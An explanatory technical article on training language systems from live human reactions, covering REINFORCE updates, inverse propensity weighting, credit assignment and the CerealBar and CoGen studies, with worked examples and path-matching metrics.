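# Learning from live human feedback: yes-or-no signals, unreliable partners and the assignment of credit

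## What it means to learn from a partner's reactions

Live feedback is any signal that a person produces while working with a deployed AI system and that the system's developers later use to train it. A person may carry out the system's instruction correctly or end up in the wrong place, press a button to rate a robot's work as good or bad, or reply in a chat with thanks, a correction, or the same question in other words. The developers turn each reaction into a number, the reward, and adjust the model to make outputs like the well-rewarded ones more probable. Each cycle of deploying a fixed model, collecting interactions and retraining is called a round, and the next round starts with the adjusted model. The person is called the partner or, when carrying out the system's instructions, the follower.

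In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) trained a model over fourteen such rounds in a game where people carry out instructions the model writes. They first trained it on a small set of human-written instructions. Everything new it learned after that came from the people playing with it, and the researchers used the same games to measure its performance.

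The more familiar way to train such a model is with written demonstrations, outputs that people compose for the model to imitate. A demonstration shows the right next word at every point in a sentence, but someone has to write it specially, whereas reactions arise from ordinary use. A reaction gives much less information. A follower who walks to the wrong card shows that the instruction failed, but not what it should have been. However, the reaction is to something the model itself produced. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the trade-off with chess. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions that a novice rarely reaches. Learning from reward is like playing your own games without a coach, when you find out only whether you won and not which moves were bad.

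Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses paid comparisons. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, traces the method to InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. Annotators compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to train the language model. Unlike the annotators, a live partner needs the output for something and usually sees only one. Comparing outputs also requires knowing what they were for. Kojima and colleagues point out that a follower cannot rank two instructions, because the follower does not know the plan they were meant to convey. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, add that earlier RLHF studies improved a model once rather than deploying and improving it repeatedly.

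Live feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgment the partner gives, on request or by choice, such as a thumbs-up or an answer to "Was everything correct?" Implicit feedback is behaviour that shows how well the system did, and it requires no effort from the partner beyond the task itself. Many systems use both. Kojima and colleagues compared the follower's path with the intended one and also asked two yes-or-no questions after each instruction. For chat logs, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as implicit feedback on the response before it. That message may contain no feedback, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) allows for user turns that offer no reliable basis for a lasting change in the model.

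### One choice, one reward

A policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible output or action; from here on, the rule is a trained model. The simplest description of a policy that learns from reactions is the contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the system sees a situation, makes one choice and learns the reward for that choice only. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) traces the name to slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player who pulls one arm learns only what that arm paid, not what the others would have paid.

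When the learner must choose a whole sentence, the number of arms is enormous. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) defines the setting for sentences, in which the learner never sees the correct output and the user supplies the score. Kreutzer and colleagues contrast this with a method that samples many translations of the same sentence and scores each against a reference. With a live user, only one translation gets a score, which they say makes the problem much harder.

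Bandit learning also credits an action only with its immediate reward, whereas reinforcement learning in general may credit an action with rewards that arrive much later. Suhr and Artzi accepted this limitation deliberately, because human feedback is noisy and people change their behaviour as the system changes. These conditions may break the assumptions behind more elaborate methods.

### The update, and what it does to a sentence

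Write $s$ for the situation, $y$ for the output, $r$ for the reward and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The basic update after one interaction is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this output becomes more probable in this situation. A reward of +1 moves them that way, a reward of −1 moves them the opposite way, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of updates REINFORCE and proved that on average they go in a direction that increases the expected reward. The core of the argument fits in one line. The expected reward in a situation is the sum over all outputs of $P_\theta(y \mid s)\, r(y)$, and since $\nabla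 P = P \, \nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid s)\, r(y) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid s)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid s)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $r \, \nabla \log P$ over outputs that the model would produce. So the developers don't need a theory of how people react. They let the model produce an output, observe the reward $r$ and multiply it by $\nabla \log P$ for that output.

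A language model writes a sentence one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word), and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$r \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, s)$$

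Every word has its own term, and the same $r$ stands in front of each.

Kojima and colleagues include "turn left and go to the yellow star" among their examples of faulty instructions. Only the last word is wrong; it should have been "triangles". If the follower does not reach the right cards and the instruction gets a reward of −1, the update lowers the probability of "star", as it should, but also lowers the probability of the seven correct words.

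The size of the push on each word depends on how uncertain the model was about that word, not on whether the word caused the mistake. In the simplest case, each word competes with one alternative and has adjustable scores of its own. If the model gave "left" a probability of 0.50 against "right", a step of size 0.4 lowers it to 0.40. If "star" also stood at 0.50, it falls by the same amount, while a word the model was nearly sure of, such as "to" at 0.98, barely moves. A correct word can therefore be pushed down as much as the mistake if the model was equally uncertain about both. In a real network, the words share parameters and their pushes partly interfere, so a small enough step is certain only to lower the probability of the sentence as a whole.

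Many samples can repair this. "Left" will also appear in instructions that succeed, where it gets +1, while "star" in front of a triangle will keep failing. A toy calculation gives a rough idea of how many samples are needed. Suppose an instruction has eight places, with one right and one wrong word available at each. The model chooses the right word nine times in ten, and the follower succeeds only if all eight are right. An instruction with the right word at a given place succeeds when the other seven are also right, about 48% of the time, for an average reward of −0.04. With the wrong word there, the reward is always −1. On average, training still makes the right word more likely despite its slightly negative reward, because the probabilities at each place must add up to one and so only the difference between the two averages matters. Individual updates vary widely, so it takes about 45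 instructions in the same situation before the average update at one place is two standard errors from zero. If the follower's carelessness flips the label at random one time in five, it takes about 130.

Developers can reduce the scatter somewhat by subtracting a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, from each reward. Williams showed that this leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, and Kreutzer and colleagues used it to speed up learning in translation. But a yes or no still carries at most one bit of information, however long the output is.

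In a simulator, 130 attempts at the same situation are easy to run. In live interaction, the same situation rarely occurs twice, and somebody has to sit through every attempt. Kojima and colleagues paid $2,895 for 27,031 instructions, about 11 cents each. Suhr and Artzi paid $15,944 for 46,573, about 34 cents each. A commercial product need not pay its users for their reactions, but it tries their patience. Suhr and Artzi started one version of their agent from about a quarter of the usual demonstrations. It learned quickly, but users rated only 2% of their interactions with it positively in the first round. Kojima and colleagues found in pilot experiments that a poor first model is likely to frustrate people, who then provide little signal to learn from. So live learning starts from a model that users can already tolerate, and the number of samples stays small by the standards of the field.

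### Data from an earlier model

Because samples are dear, developers reuse them: both of these projects trained each new model on the interactions of all earlier rounds. The proof above, however, assumes outputs that the current model would produce. Interactions from an earlier round are off-policy data, which means that a policy other than the one in training produced them. (Some writers, Thinking Machines among them, use "off-policy" for imitating an outside source.)

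The standard correction is the inverse propensity weight, the output's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that produced it:

$$w = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid s)}{P_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid s)}$$

The developers multiply the update by a weight, $w$. Suppose the old model wrote an instruction with probability 0.10 and the new model would write it with probability 0.02. The weight is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, so the example counts a fifth as much, because the new model would produce it a fifth as often. Averaged over the old model's outputs, the weighted rewards equal the new model's expected reward, provided that the old model gave every relevant output a nonzero probability.

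The weight also helps when rewards can be negative. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a model that trains on a failed sentence can keep improving its objective indefinitely by making the sentence less probable. Kojima and colleagues warn that such examples quickly dominate training. Multiplying by the weight reduces a failed sentence's influence as its probability shrinks. For successes, however, the weight can become too large. If a new model raises the probability of each of eight words from 0.5 to 0.6, the sentence's weight is 1.2 to the eighth power, or 4.3, and it would be larger still for a longer sentence. Suhr and Artzi, whose agent chooses single movements, therefore cap the weight at 1.

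### Three questions of credit

Credit assignment means deciding what caused a reward. With live feedback, it can be unclear which part of an output caused the reward, which moment in a sequence caused it, or whether the system or the partner caused the result.

The eight-word instruction raises the question of how to divide credit among its words. Current research on language-model agents tries to improve on giving every word the same reward. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first determines how much credit a whole action deserves, then distributes that amount over the action's tokens. In an example from *VETTA* (2026), an agent in a text simulation of household tasks had to look at a book under a desk lamp, and succeeded in three turns. The turn in which it picked up the book received a credit of 2.348. Within that turn, the method added 0.180 for the word "take" and subtracted 0.695 for "from".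 One successful run cannot establish whether "from" really contributed less. Thinking Machines had a stronger model grade every token of a weaker model's wrong solution. The stronger model penalised the words that began a wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the preceding text. This is close to what one would want for "star", but it requires a teacher that knows better than the learner, and a partner who says only yes or no cannot provide the same guidance.

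Timing becomes a problem when the system acts more than once before a reaction arrives. If an agent turns, walks and turns again, and the user then presses a button for "bad", the press may refer to the last movement or to the decision three steps earlier to go that way. Suhr and Artzi assume that a press comes 0.2 seconds after its cause, and they let actions without feedback inherit the reward of a later action, up to eight actions ahead. Williams found the plain update especially slow when a single reward comes at the end of an episode, which did not surprise him because the update works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". The problem gets worse as episodes get longer. Zhang puts the episodes of current agents at ten to more than a hundred turns, so one wrong step at turn three can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct steps after it.

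Live feedback differs from other training signals most in that the result depends partly on the partner. In Suhr and Artzi's experiments, where people instructed the agent, more than a third of the remaining cases in which it missed a card could be attributed to badly written instructions. Partners can also err in the system's favour. Kojima and colleagues suspect that their followers made up for missing directions by looking around until they found the card, and the model then received full credit for an instruction that had left out the landmark. More samples can compensate for followers who slip at random, as in the toy calculation. But followers who reliably rescue vague instructions teach the model that such instructions are good, and more data from the same followers reinforces this, so these errors need a different remedy.

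Zhang proves that when something the log does not record affects the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether a choice helped or hurt. Suppose terse instructions always went to skilled followers and long ones to beginners, and everybody succeeded. Beginners might have failed with terse instructions, or skilled followers might have stopped reading long ones, but the records would be identical in either case. A system that picks its wording at random, regardless of who is listening, avoids this problem because both kinds of follower receive both kinds of instruction. It learns what works on average across its partners, but not whether any particular failure was due to the wording or to the follower not paying attention.

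## A game in which people carry out the system's instructions

CerealBar is a game for two players, a leader and a follower, who collect cards together in a small three-dimensional landscape. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019) introduced it to train software to play the follower and carry out a human leader's instructions. Kojima and colleagues swapped the roles, so their system leads and a person follows.

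The cards lie on a grid of hexagons, among houses, mountains and ponds that can block a player's view. Each card shows one or more copies of a shape in a single colour, such as two orange triangles. Players select or deselect a card by stepping onto it. Three selected cards that all differ in colour, shape and number make a set, which earns the pair a point. In the original game only the selected cards then disappeared, but Kojima and colleagues replace all the cards so that followers cannot rely on remembering where a card was. The leader sees the entire map but has fewer moves per turn. The follower has more moves but sees only what lies ahead, and cannot write back to ask what the leader meant.

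### A hidden plan and two questions

A program that does no learning makes the leader's decisions. It works out which cards would complete the next set, finds the shortest paths for the two players to reach them, and then moves the leader. The follower's part of the route is called the plan. It is a list of positions and directions to face, and the follower never sees it. A neural network receives the plan and the map and writes an instruction in English.

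The network therefore controls only the wording. Few deployed systems separate planning from wording this clearly. Because the planner always produces a valid route, when a follower picks up the wrong card, the fault lies with the instruction or the follower.

The network uses the first four layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Before the first round, Kojima and colleagues trained it on 7,147 instructions from 360 games between people. They judged this to be just enough data for followers to tolerate the network's instructions.

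The follower walks until the job seems done, or gives up if the instruction makes no sense. The screen then shows the follower's path on an overhead view of the landscape, but not the plan, along with two yes-or-no questions. The first, on perceived correctness, is "Did you follow all parts of the Leader's command and find everything correct?" Followers should answer yes only if they believe they did what the instruction asked, the cards and landmarks were as described, and the actions made sense. The second, on grammaticality, is whether the instruction was grammatical and well written, regardless of the state of the map.

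A yes on correctness means only that the follower thinks the path matched the instruction. The follower does not know which cards were intended, so they can answer yes without having reached them.

The followers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform who had passed a tutorial and a quiz. They earned 15 cents per game and another 10 cents per instruction if they kept to the guidelines, and the game's score rewarded them for finding the right cards. The study therefore tests learning from cooperative and fairly competent partners.

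### From a walk to a training example

Each interaction leaves a record of the map, the plan, the instruction, the follower's path and the two answers. Kojima and colleagues use three rules to turn these records into training examples.

1. **A "no" to either question gives a negative example.** Suppose the plan leads to some yellow triangles and the model writes "turn left and go to the yellow star". The follower finds no yellow star, gives up and answers no on correctness. The instruction gets a reward of −1 as a description of the plan.
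2. **Two "yes" answers give a positive example in which the follower's path replaces the plan.** Suppose the plan leads to a black heart straight ahead, but the model writes "grab the black heart to your left", and another black heart happens to lie on the left. The follower takes that one and answers yes twice. The instruction failed to convey the plan, but it describes the walk to the left-hand heart correctly. It gets +1 as a description of that walk.
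3. **Two "yes" answers and a path that follows the plan give a further positive example, with the plan itself.** The model tells the follower to turn right, go past the lake and collect the three blue circles. The follower does so and is satisfied. The instruction gets +1 as a description of the plan as well as of the path.

If the plan includes cards, a path counts as following it when the follower selects the right cards, whatever the route. If the plan is to wait, the follower must stay in place but may turn around.

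Relabelling means treating what the follower did as the plan the instruction described. It works because the network is learning the general skill of describing routes, and any route with a fitting description is a valid example of that skill. A simple pass-or-fail signal would count the walk to the wrong heart only as a failure, but relabelling turns it into an instruction with a matching route, the kind of example that people otherwise write by hand.

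Its weakness is that it relies on the follower's judgment. If a follower confuses left and right, takes a different black heart on the right and answers yes twice, the resulting training pair will use "left" to describe a walk to the right. A follower who clicks yes without thinking can produce a mismatched pair from any path.

Under these rules, the original plan in the example with the two hearts produces no negative example, so nothing directly discourages the model from writing "left" when the card is straight ahead. It has to learn this indirectly, from seeing "left" with walks to the left. A follower who collects exactly the right cards but finds the grammar poor still produces a −1. When a follower answers no, the path they walked yields no example. Kojima and colleagues reason that such paths tend to be arbitrary and the model would hardly ever write that instruction for them anyway,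 so there is little to suppress.

### How failures can take over the training

Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, failed sentences can dominate the training. The natural logarithm is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01, −6.9 at 0.001 and −9.2 at 0.0001. Each further tenfold reduction in a failed sentence's probability improves the objective by another 2.3, even though the model has already practically stopped writing the sentence. Raising a successful sentence's probability from 0.5 to 1 improves the objective by only 0.7.

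Kojima and colleagues keep failed sentences in check with the inverse propensity weight, which they apply to failures only:

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r = +1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{P_\theta(y \mid s)}{P_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid s)} & \text{if } r = -1 \end{cases}$$

Here the situation $s$ includes the plan. Suppose the model wrote a failed instruction with probability 0.01, and training has since reduced this to 0.001. The weight is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the example now has a tenth of its original influence. At a probability of 0.0001, it has a hundredth. If training on other examples raises the failed instruction's probability to, say, 0.03, the weight rises to 3 and the update lowers that probability more strongly.

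A line of algebra shows that this removes the problem altogether. Since $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, the weighted update for a failure uses

$$\frac{P_\theta}{P_{\theta_{\text{old}}}} \, \nabla \log P_\theta = \frac{\nabla P_\theta}{P_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}$$

So the training in effect lowers the ratio of the new probability to the old one. This ratio is 1 when the two models agree and cannot fall below 0. Cutting a probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the ratio to 0.1, which is nine-tenths of the possible improvement, so there is little to gain from cutting it further. When Kojima and colleagues trained on failures without the weight, the system was largely unusable, and they did not test it with followers.

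Successes keep a weight of 1 because their weights could otherwise grow too large. Learning from a success is then the same as imitating a written demonstration, except that the model wrote the demonstration. But the training no longer correctly estimates the new model's expected reward. A sentence that succeeded in round two still has its full weight in round fourteen, even if the model has since learned a better wording. Kojima and colleagues mention capping the weight instead, as Suhr and Artzi later did.

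### Fourteen rounds with live followers

Each round of the main study had about 100 games. Kojima and colleagues count a task as complete if the follower visits every card in the plan or, when the plan is to wait, stays in place. Task completion rose from 44.7% in the first round to 79.3% in the last. The average game score rose from 4.5 to 10.4, and the followers' paths came closer to the planned ones. The share of "yes" answers from followers rose from 47.9% to 78.6% on the instructions' correctness and from 88.9% to 99.2% on their grammar.

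Better scores need not mean a better model. Workers who play for many rounds may simply become better followers. To check this, Kojima and colleagues brought the first model back in the final round and assigned each game at random to the old model or the new one, without telling the workers which they had. They also included a third model, which used only the initial data but trained for as many steps as the final model, in case longer training explained the gains. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, by the number of cards in the plan. (The overall figures differ from those above by a tenth of a point.)

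| Model and round | All plans | No card | One card | Two cards | Three cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, round 1 | 44.8 | 84.1 | 64.9 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| First model, round 14 | 45.1 | 84.5 | 62.1 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| First model with longer training, round 14 | 49.6 | 76.6 | 63.8 | 24.8 | 7.4 |
| Final model, round 14 | 79.4 | 99.6 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 33.0 |

The first model did no better with experienced followers than it had at the start, and longer training explains about five of the 35 points gained. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the new data. A smaller part of the gain may have come from followers getting used to the later models' phrasing, which would not help them with the first model. Only a test with newcomers could measure that effect.

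Most of the progress came on plans with two cards, where completion rose from about one in ten to almost three in four. Plans with three cards improved much more slowly. They make up 7.9% of what the planner produces, but followers picked up three cards in only 0.7% of the initial examples. Because the model almost never succeeded on these plans at first, it had almost no successes to learn from. Improvement picked up only around round eight, after which each success made the next one more likely.

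### Which parts of the method mattered

In a further experiment of seven rounds, Kojima and colleagues compared the full system with four variants, with 63,189 instructions in all. Most of the changes made little difference to task completion. The variant trained only on positive examples did slightly worse, and its vocabulary and sentence length shrank faster. This may be because training on failures spreads probability over other sentences, which keeps the model from repeatedly using the same few.

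Another variant ignored the two questions and counted every completed task as a success and every other task as a failure. Its task completion improved about as much as the full system's, but its followers answered yes to the correctness question less often. So the implicit signal was enough to teach the model to guide people to the right cards, and adding the explicit answers made the instructions seem more accurate to followers.

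This variant also did not relabel mismatches. When a follower went to the wrong cards, the variant recorded a failure instead of pairing the instruction with the path the follower took. It still kept up on task completion, which suggests that relabelling was less important than one might expect, at least in this game. But the experiment changed the questions and the relabelling at the same time, so it does not separate their effects.

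The remaining variants concerned the training procedure. The full system was an ensemble of four models, and one of them, chosen at random, wrote each instruction. A single model performed about as well on average but was riskier, because Kojima and colleagues had no reliable automatic test of a newly trained model's quality, and in the long study the best and worst models of a round differed by as much as 13 points in task completion. Continuing to train the previous round's model, with some old examples mixed in, worked as well as starting again from GPT-2 each time and was faster.

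A separate test compared live feedback with written demonstrations. After each round, one system trained on its new interactions and the other on the same number of additional instructions from games between people. The system with live feedback completed more tasks overall throughout the seven rounds, but it did not consistently do better on plans with two or three cards, especially in the early rounds.

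This result is surprising because a demonstration carries much more information than a yes or no. Kojima and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the live examples are sentences that the model itself is likely to write, so the feedback concerns mistakes it actually makes. Second, the live examples involve the planner's own routes, whereas the demonstrations describe routes chosen by human leaders, who plan differently. The system with live feedback was therefore trained on the type of route that both systems had to describe. The comparison does not separate the two explanations. It shows that live feedback can be the better source of data for a particular system, but it does not show that a yes or no is more informative than a demonstrated sentence.

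### Vague instructions that succeed

While the scores rose, the instructions became shorter and the vocabulary smaller. This was partly an improvement, because the model had stopped mentioning cards and landmarks that were not there, but it had also begun to leave out landmarks that the follower needed. Kojima and colleagues counted an instruction as faulty if the follower departed from the plan or answered no to a question. They drew 100 faulty instructions at random from the first round and 100 from the last, and sorted them by type of error. Underspecified instructions, which leave out something necessary, rose from 8 in the first sample to 26 in the second.

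Those are shares of the errors, however, and errors became much rarer. In the first round 68.5% of all instructions were faulty, in the last only 26.8%. Multiplying the two gives the number per 100 instructions of any kind: 8% of 68.5 is 5.5, and 26% of 26.8 is 7.0. The same calculation for the other types gives the right-hand half of this table. (One instruction can have several errors.)

| Type of error | Per 100 faulty instructions, round 1 | Round 14 | Per 100 instructions, round 1 | Round 14 |
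|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or extra cards | 75 | 39 | 51.4 | 10.5 |
| Wrong direction | 30 | 35 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| Wrong actions or conditions | 28 | 14 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Irrelevant landmarks | 13 | 1 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Implausible instructions | 11 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Underspecified | 8 | 26 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Underspecification did not triple, although the raw counts might suggest it did. With samples of 100, the difference between 5.5 and 7.0 is well within chance. But underspecification did not fall, while every other type of error fell by more than half. The conference slides for *Continual Learning for Grounded Language Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) report improvement in all categories of error, but the counts do not support that for underspecified instructions.

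The true number is probably higher than seven in a hundred, because the sample contains only instructions that visibly went wrong. It leaves out any instruction that lacked a landmark but whose follower still found the card and didn't complain.

Kojima and colleagues suspect that this happens. Suppose the card with two orange triangles lies behind a hill, beyond a house. A good instruction would direct the follower past the house, while a poor one would mention only the two orange triangles. Given the poor instruction, the follower looks left and right, walks round the hill, finds the card and answers yes to both questions, because the instruction was grammatical and the follower carried it out. The poor instruction gets the same +1 as the good one, and another +1 as a description of the detour. Neither question covers whether the instruction was sufficient, and the rule for matching a path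 to the plan depends only on the cards, so the wasted steps do not count.

Followers who explore can greatly weaken the signal, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose instructions that mention the landmark succeed 90% of the time. Instructions that leave it out succeed 40% of the time with followers who don't explore and 85% of the time with followers who do. If success earns +1 and failure −1, the average reward for mentioning the landmark is 0.8. The average for leaving it out is −0.2 with followers who don't explore and 0.7 with those who do. With followers who don't explore, the two wordings therefore differ by a full point, and five or six instructions of each kind are enough to tell them apart at two standard errors. With explorers, the difference is a tenth of a point, and it takes about 350 of each. If explorers always find the card whichever wording they get, the average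 rewards are equal and more data can't distinguish the wordings.

Equal rewards explain why the model does not learn to keep its landmarks, but not why its vocabulary shrinks. Kojima and colleagues point to the growing share of the model's own sentences in its training data, which reinforces the words it already prefers. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 probably adds to this, because it squares the probabilities of the possible next words and rescales them to add up to one. A word with a probability of 0.70, against a single alternative at 0.30, then appears about 84% of the time. If both words succeed equally often and the next model learns these proportions, it will choose the more likely word about 97% of the time. Failures and the original human instructions slow this process, but a word that never caused an error can still disappear within a few rounds.

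People also shorten their language as they get used to each other, and Kojima and colleagues compare the system's development with studies of human conversation in which this happened. In most of those studies, the players had to refer to the same objects repeatedly. But in *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, Effenberger, Singh and colleagues (2021) found that human leaders in CerealBar make their instructions more complex as their followers gain skill, because a skilled follower can do more with a longer instruction. The 795 games they studied came from the same collection that supplied the system's first examples. The system's shift to shorter, simpler language is therefore hard to explain as a natural adaptation to the game.

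### Proposals for a better signal

Kojima and colleagues make three proposals for getting more out of each interaction. The first is to replace the yes-or-no signal with a continuous measure of how similar the follower's path is to the plan. They already computed such a measure to evaluate the system but did not train on it. Of the three proposals, this one most directly addresses the problem of the explorers, because a long detour would lower the reward even if it ended at the right card. But the reward could also fall when a follower left the planned path for a good reason, such as a more convenient route.

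They also propose to model how reliable each follower is and to give less weight to feedback from unreliable ones. This would help against followers who click yes without thinking or fail to follow a clear instruction, but not against explorers, who look like the best followers. If the system judged followers by how often they reach the right cards, it would give more weight to the people who hide the omissions in its instructions.

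Their remaining proposal is to weight the two questions differently. At present, a complaint about grammar brings the same penalty as an instruction that cannot be carried out. In the first round, when 11% of the answers on grammar were negative, a milder penalty for grammar could have spared some clumsy but effective instructions. By the last round, fewer than 1% were negative, so the change would hardly have mattered.

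Kojima and colleagues suggest other ways to counter the loss of vocabulary. One is to reward varied language directly. Another is to ask people to write an instruction whenever the system fails to convey a plan, which would add words the model does not produce by itself. They also point to how people repair misunderstandings in conversation, where a partner's rephrasing can show which part of a sentence caused the confusion.

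### A system that also listens

A system that sometimes listens instead of speaking can get new words from people without asking them to write anything extra. *CoGen* (Gul and Artzi, 2024) tested this in a reference game. Two players see the same ten tangrams (abstract figures made of seven standard pieces) in different orders. The speaker describes one, and the listener has to pick it out. A single model with eight billion parameters played both roles, always with a human partner. It received +1 when the listener chose correctly and −1 otherwise, and the failures carried the same inverse propensity weight as in CerealBar.

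Gul and Artzi connected the two roles in two ways. The first, data sharing, uses each success twice. If a person writes "swan facing right" and the model picks the correct image, the exchange becomes a positive example for listening. It also becomes a positive example for speaking, because it shows that "swan facing right" describes that image well. Likewise, a description that the model wrote and a person understood becomes an example for listening. As with relabelling, the model gets a second training example from one interaction without extra work from the partner.

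Only successful rounds are converted into training examples for the other role. If a human listener picks the wrong image, the description may have been poor or the listener may have made a mistake. Converting that round into a listening example with a reward of −1 would teach the model not to pick the image the listener chose, and would imply that the description was valid for a different image. Gul and Artzi found in early pilots that such examples did not help.

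The second connection, joint inference, works while the game is in progress. When the model listens, it combines the probability of each image given the words with the probability that it would itself use those words for that image. Gul and Artzi's poster for the study gives an example with four images and the description "the swimming swan". The listening side of the model gives image D a probability of 0.35 and image A 0.25, but the speaking side would produce these words with a probability of 0.45 for A and 0.25 for D. The products are 0.1125 for A and 0.0875 for D, so the model chooses A. When the model speaks, it generates several candidate descriptions and favors those from which its listening side would identify the right image.

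The model started from 104 successful games between people. Gul and Artzi then ran four rounds with paid workers, at a cost of $12,980. They compared the full system with versions that lacked one or both connections. All versions ran at the same time, with random assignment. Each version played 2,000 games in each role in the first round, and that number rose by 500 each round.

As a listener, the full system improved from 53.3% to 72.8% correct. As a speaker, it got people to pick the right image 78.1% of the time, up from 52.0%. The version without either connection rose from 42.6% to about 58% as a listener and from 48.5% to about 61% as a speaker, finishing 14.8 and 17.1 points behind the full system. The full system was already better in its second round, with less than a third of the data, than this version was in its last. Gul and Artzi repeated the check from CerealBar by bringing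 back the first full model in the final round. It scored only 0.4 points better as a listener and 2.6 points better as a speaker than it had at first, so the workers' growing experience explains little of the gain.

The vocabulary still shrank in every version. It shrank least in the full system, which also produced the most new words in each round, though far fewer than people used. On an automatic measure of similarity to human writing, the version without connections drifted away from human language, while the full system moved closer to it. Data sharing had the largest effect on this similarity. It also gave the model far more human language to learn from. At the first round's accuracy, about 1,070 of the 2,000 descriptions people wrote would have qualified as speaking examples, ten times the original 104.

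These results support the view that a model loses vocabulary partly because it trains on its own sentences. They provide less evidence about explorers, because listeners in the reference game can't explore. A listener chooses once among ten images, and usually chooses wrongly if the description is vague. Even so, the version without connections increasingly described a given tangram the same way regardless of the images around it. This resembles the missing landmark in CerealBar, since a good description mentions what distinguishes the target from the other images. Joint inference kept the descriptions more varied, although Gul and Artzi call their analysis of this point rudimentary.

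Data sharing adds a person's description to the speaking data only if the model understood it. The model therefore learns first from people whose language is already close to its own, and learns from unusual descriptions only once its comprehension improves. Offensive or misleading language can still enter the data if the model understands it. Gul and Artzi warn that, outside a controlled study, copying partners' words could pass on their biases and expose the model to hostile users. They kept the same group of workers throughout, so they could not observe how newcomers would have changed what the model learned.

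## Scoring how closely a path matches the plan

Kojima and colleagues propose a reward for how closely the follower's path matches the plan. This reward depends heavily on the choice of measure, because the usual measures can rate a failed walk above a successful one.

### Two ways to compare paths

Kojima and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to evaluate their system. Picture the plan as a heap of earth spread evenly over its cells, and the follower's path as another heap of the same total weight. The earth mover's distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work is an amount of earth times the distance it travels. For a plan $R$ with $m$ cells and a path $Q$ with $n$ cells,

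$$\mathrm{EMD}(R,Q) = \min_{f_{ij} \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d(r_i, q_j) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j f_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}, \;\; \sum_i f_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two cells, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount of earth that goes from plan cell $i$ to path cell $j$. The two conditions mean that every plan cell gives up its whole share and every path cell receives its whole share.

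Over the fourteen rounds in CerealBar, the average distance fell from 1.73 to 0.88. This average includes followers who went to the wrong cards, so it does not show whether those who found the right ones took more direct routes.

The earth mover's distance also ignores order. A follower who walks clockwise round a pond covers the same cells as one who walks anticlockwise, so the distance between their paths is zero, even if the instruction began with "turn left" and only one of them turned left.

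Dynamic time warping (DTW) takes order into account. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, adapted it to navigation from fields such as speech processing. It pairs the cells of the plan with the cells of the path, start with start and end with end. In between, each new pair moves one cell forward along the plan, the path or both, and never backward. A cell can belong to several pairs, so the two paths may differ in length. DTW is the smallest total distance that any such pairing $W$ can achieve:

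$$\mathrm{DTW}(R,Q) = \min_{W} \sum_{(i,j) \in W} d(r_i, q_j)$$

Normalized DTW, or nDTW, turns this total into a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a perfect match:

$$\mathrm{nDTW}(R,Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R| \cdot d_{th}}\right)$$

$|R|$ is the number of cells in the plan, and $d_{th}$ is a threshold distance that determines how quickly the score drops.

### A near miss and a detour

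Suppose distance on a square grid is the number of moves between two cells, the plan is a straight line of five cells, and the threshold is 3. One follower walks along the line but stops at the fourth cell. The first four plan cells match exactly and the fifth is one move from where the follower stopped, so DTW is 1 and the score is exp(−1/15), about 0.94.

Another follower steps sideways at the start, walks three cells along the neighbouring row, steps back onto the line and reaches the goal. Four cells of this route are one move off the line, so DTW is 4 and the score is exp(−4/15), about 0.77.

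If success means finishing on the last cell, the follower who stopped short failed but still scored higher than the one who made the detour and succeeded. The path that stopped short is also closer to the plan by earth mover's distance, at 0.50 compared with 0.77 for the detour.

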